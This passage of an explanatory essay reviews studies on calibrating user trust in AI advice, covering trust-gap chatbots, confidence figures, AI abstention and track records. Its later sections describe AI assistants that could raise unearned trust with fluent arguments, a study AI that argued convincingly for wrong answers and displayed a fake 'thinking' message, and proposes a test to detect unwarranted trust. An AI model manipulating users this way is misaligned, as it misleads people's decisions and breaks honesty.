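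The assistant also acted on users' level of trust without checking whether the AI deserved it. Suppose a counter-explanation makes users reject 20% of the wrong advice and 5% of the right advice that they would otherwise have accepted. If the AI is right in 55 of 100 disagreements, the counter-explanation prevents nine errors and causes about three. If the AI is right in 90, it prevents two and causes between four and five. The science experiment with a well-calibrated AI was close to the first case, since the AI was right 71% of the time and people alone 67%. The same rule could do harm with an AI that is much more accurate than its users.

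A prototype chatbot described by Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tries to avoid this by comparing two estimates:

trust gap = estimated user trust − estimated trustworthiness of the system

The software intervenes only when the gap between a user's trust and the system's estimated trustworthiness passes a threshold, so it would not intervene for a user with trust of 0.90 in a system rated 0.88. But the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark, not from evidence about the task, and an observer entered the later evidence by hand. The 15 recorded sessions show that the software runs and where its rules go wrong, but they don't show that it improves anyone's decisions.

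Any such system also needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason asked users to rate their trust after every problem, and found that asking made little difference to how much people relied on the AI. They also tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy, from whether it had done better than the user, and from running averages that gave recent results more weight. The best method's estimates correlated at 0.51 with the ratings. No method scored above 0.5 at detecting high or low trust, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. An assistant using these estimates would often argue for its answer to someone who already trusted it too much.

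### Honest uncertainty, silence and a record of results

An assistant can also help without knowing anything about the user's trust, for example by stating its confidence accurately, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Its stated confidence must also vary with the chance of error. An AI that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% on every question is accurate on average, but the user can't tell which answers to check. People can learn to read confidence figures over repeated trials, as the experiment with coloured dots showed, at least when they get immediate feedback.

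Another option is for the AI to withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how 455 people responded to this over eight personal-finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other received no advice on two of them, and the researchers had told participants that the AI advised only when its advice would be beneficial.

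Both groups got advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their financial skills highly, 53.3% accepted this advice after using the selective AI, compared with 38.2% after using the AI that always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower with the selective AI (68.1% against 73.4%), a difference that could be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues also found that self-rated experts accepted less advice as the session went on, and that the selective AI slowed this decline.

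The researchers attribute the effect to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own view. Another possible explanation is that the other AI put confident people off by contradicting them needlessly. Where the selective AI was silent, the other AI recommended an alternative even to people who had already chosen well. If this explains the effect, the silences themselves did little.

The silences were also random and all the advice was sound, so the experiment measured how willing people were to accept advice, not how well they judged it. Participants got no feedback, and the experiment did not test whether people would learn over many decisions that silence means the question is hard. It also did not test an assistant that asks the user a question when it is unsure. A question might be more useful than silence, because the user could supply a fact the AI lacks.

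*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of showing people an AI's record of past results. After ten practice cases, 272 people judged whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, and learned after each decision whether they were right. Most had help from an AI that was right on 80% of cases. One group saw the AI's confidence in each case, and another saw its accuracy on similar individuals.

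| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. The researchers had made both kinds of figure misleading for half of the AI's errors, and people in these groups accepted more of the errors with high figures and fewer of those with low ones. They were using the figures, which therefore helped them only to the extent that they were accurate. Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how they responded to either kind of error.

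The accuracy figures came from earlier data and did not change as participants used the AI. A running record of one user's results, sorted by task, is therefore still a proposal. It would also take time to become precise. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, 100 checked answers give an estimate that is usually within about eight percentage points. If those answers are split equally among five tasks, the estimate for each task is usually within about 18 points. Undetected errors would make the record overstate the AI's accuracy, and results from before an update to the AI might no longer apply.

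### Could such a system raise trust it has not earned?

A system that tracks and adjusts a user's trust could benefit its maker and harm the user. The company behind an assistant usually gains when people use it more. Trust estimates would show the company which users are having doubts, and a fluent argument could restore their trust whether or not the AI is right.

Some of the methods already tested come close to misleading people. Srinivasan and Thomason had a language model write convincing arguments for their simulated AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and showed a "thinking" message when no extra reasoning was taking place. In the finance experiment, self-rated experts became more willing to accept advice from an AI that appeared selective but chose at random. Experience may protect people only slowly. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports that trust depended mainly on the explanation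 people were currently reading, and declined gradually as they saw more misleading ones.

Srinivasan and Thomason reply that the purpose of modelling users' trust is to help people notice when trust is getting in the way of their reasoning. They reject using it to manipulate people, and want assistants to tell users that they are doing it. Disclosure would help, but users can't easily check a designer's intentions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) defines trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A better safeguard follows from this definition, which is to check whether a message raises acceptance just as much when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If it does, the extra trust is unwarranted.

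To pass this test, a message must raise acceptance of the AI's right advice by more percentage points than acceptance of its wrong advice. Overall accuracy can improve without this. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, and a persuasive message raises acceptance of its right advice from 40% to 60% and of its wrong advice from 20% to 40%. Users gain 14 right answers and lose six, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad. The supporting explanations passed at moments of low trust, when the sum of the two error rates (rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice) fell by 9% to 38%.

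Researchers could check this because they knew the right answers. A company often doesn't know them and may have little reason to find out, so an outside evaluator would need to test the assistant on questions with known answers. Confidence figures and records of past results make it harder to steer users, because the assistant can show every user the same evidence, however much they trust it. This evidence can still mislead users if the company chooses which results to count.
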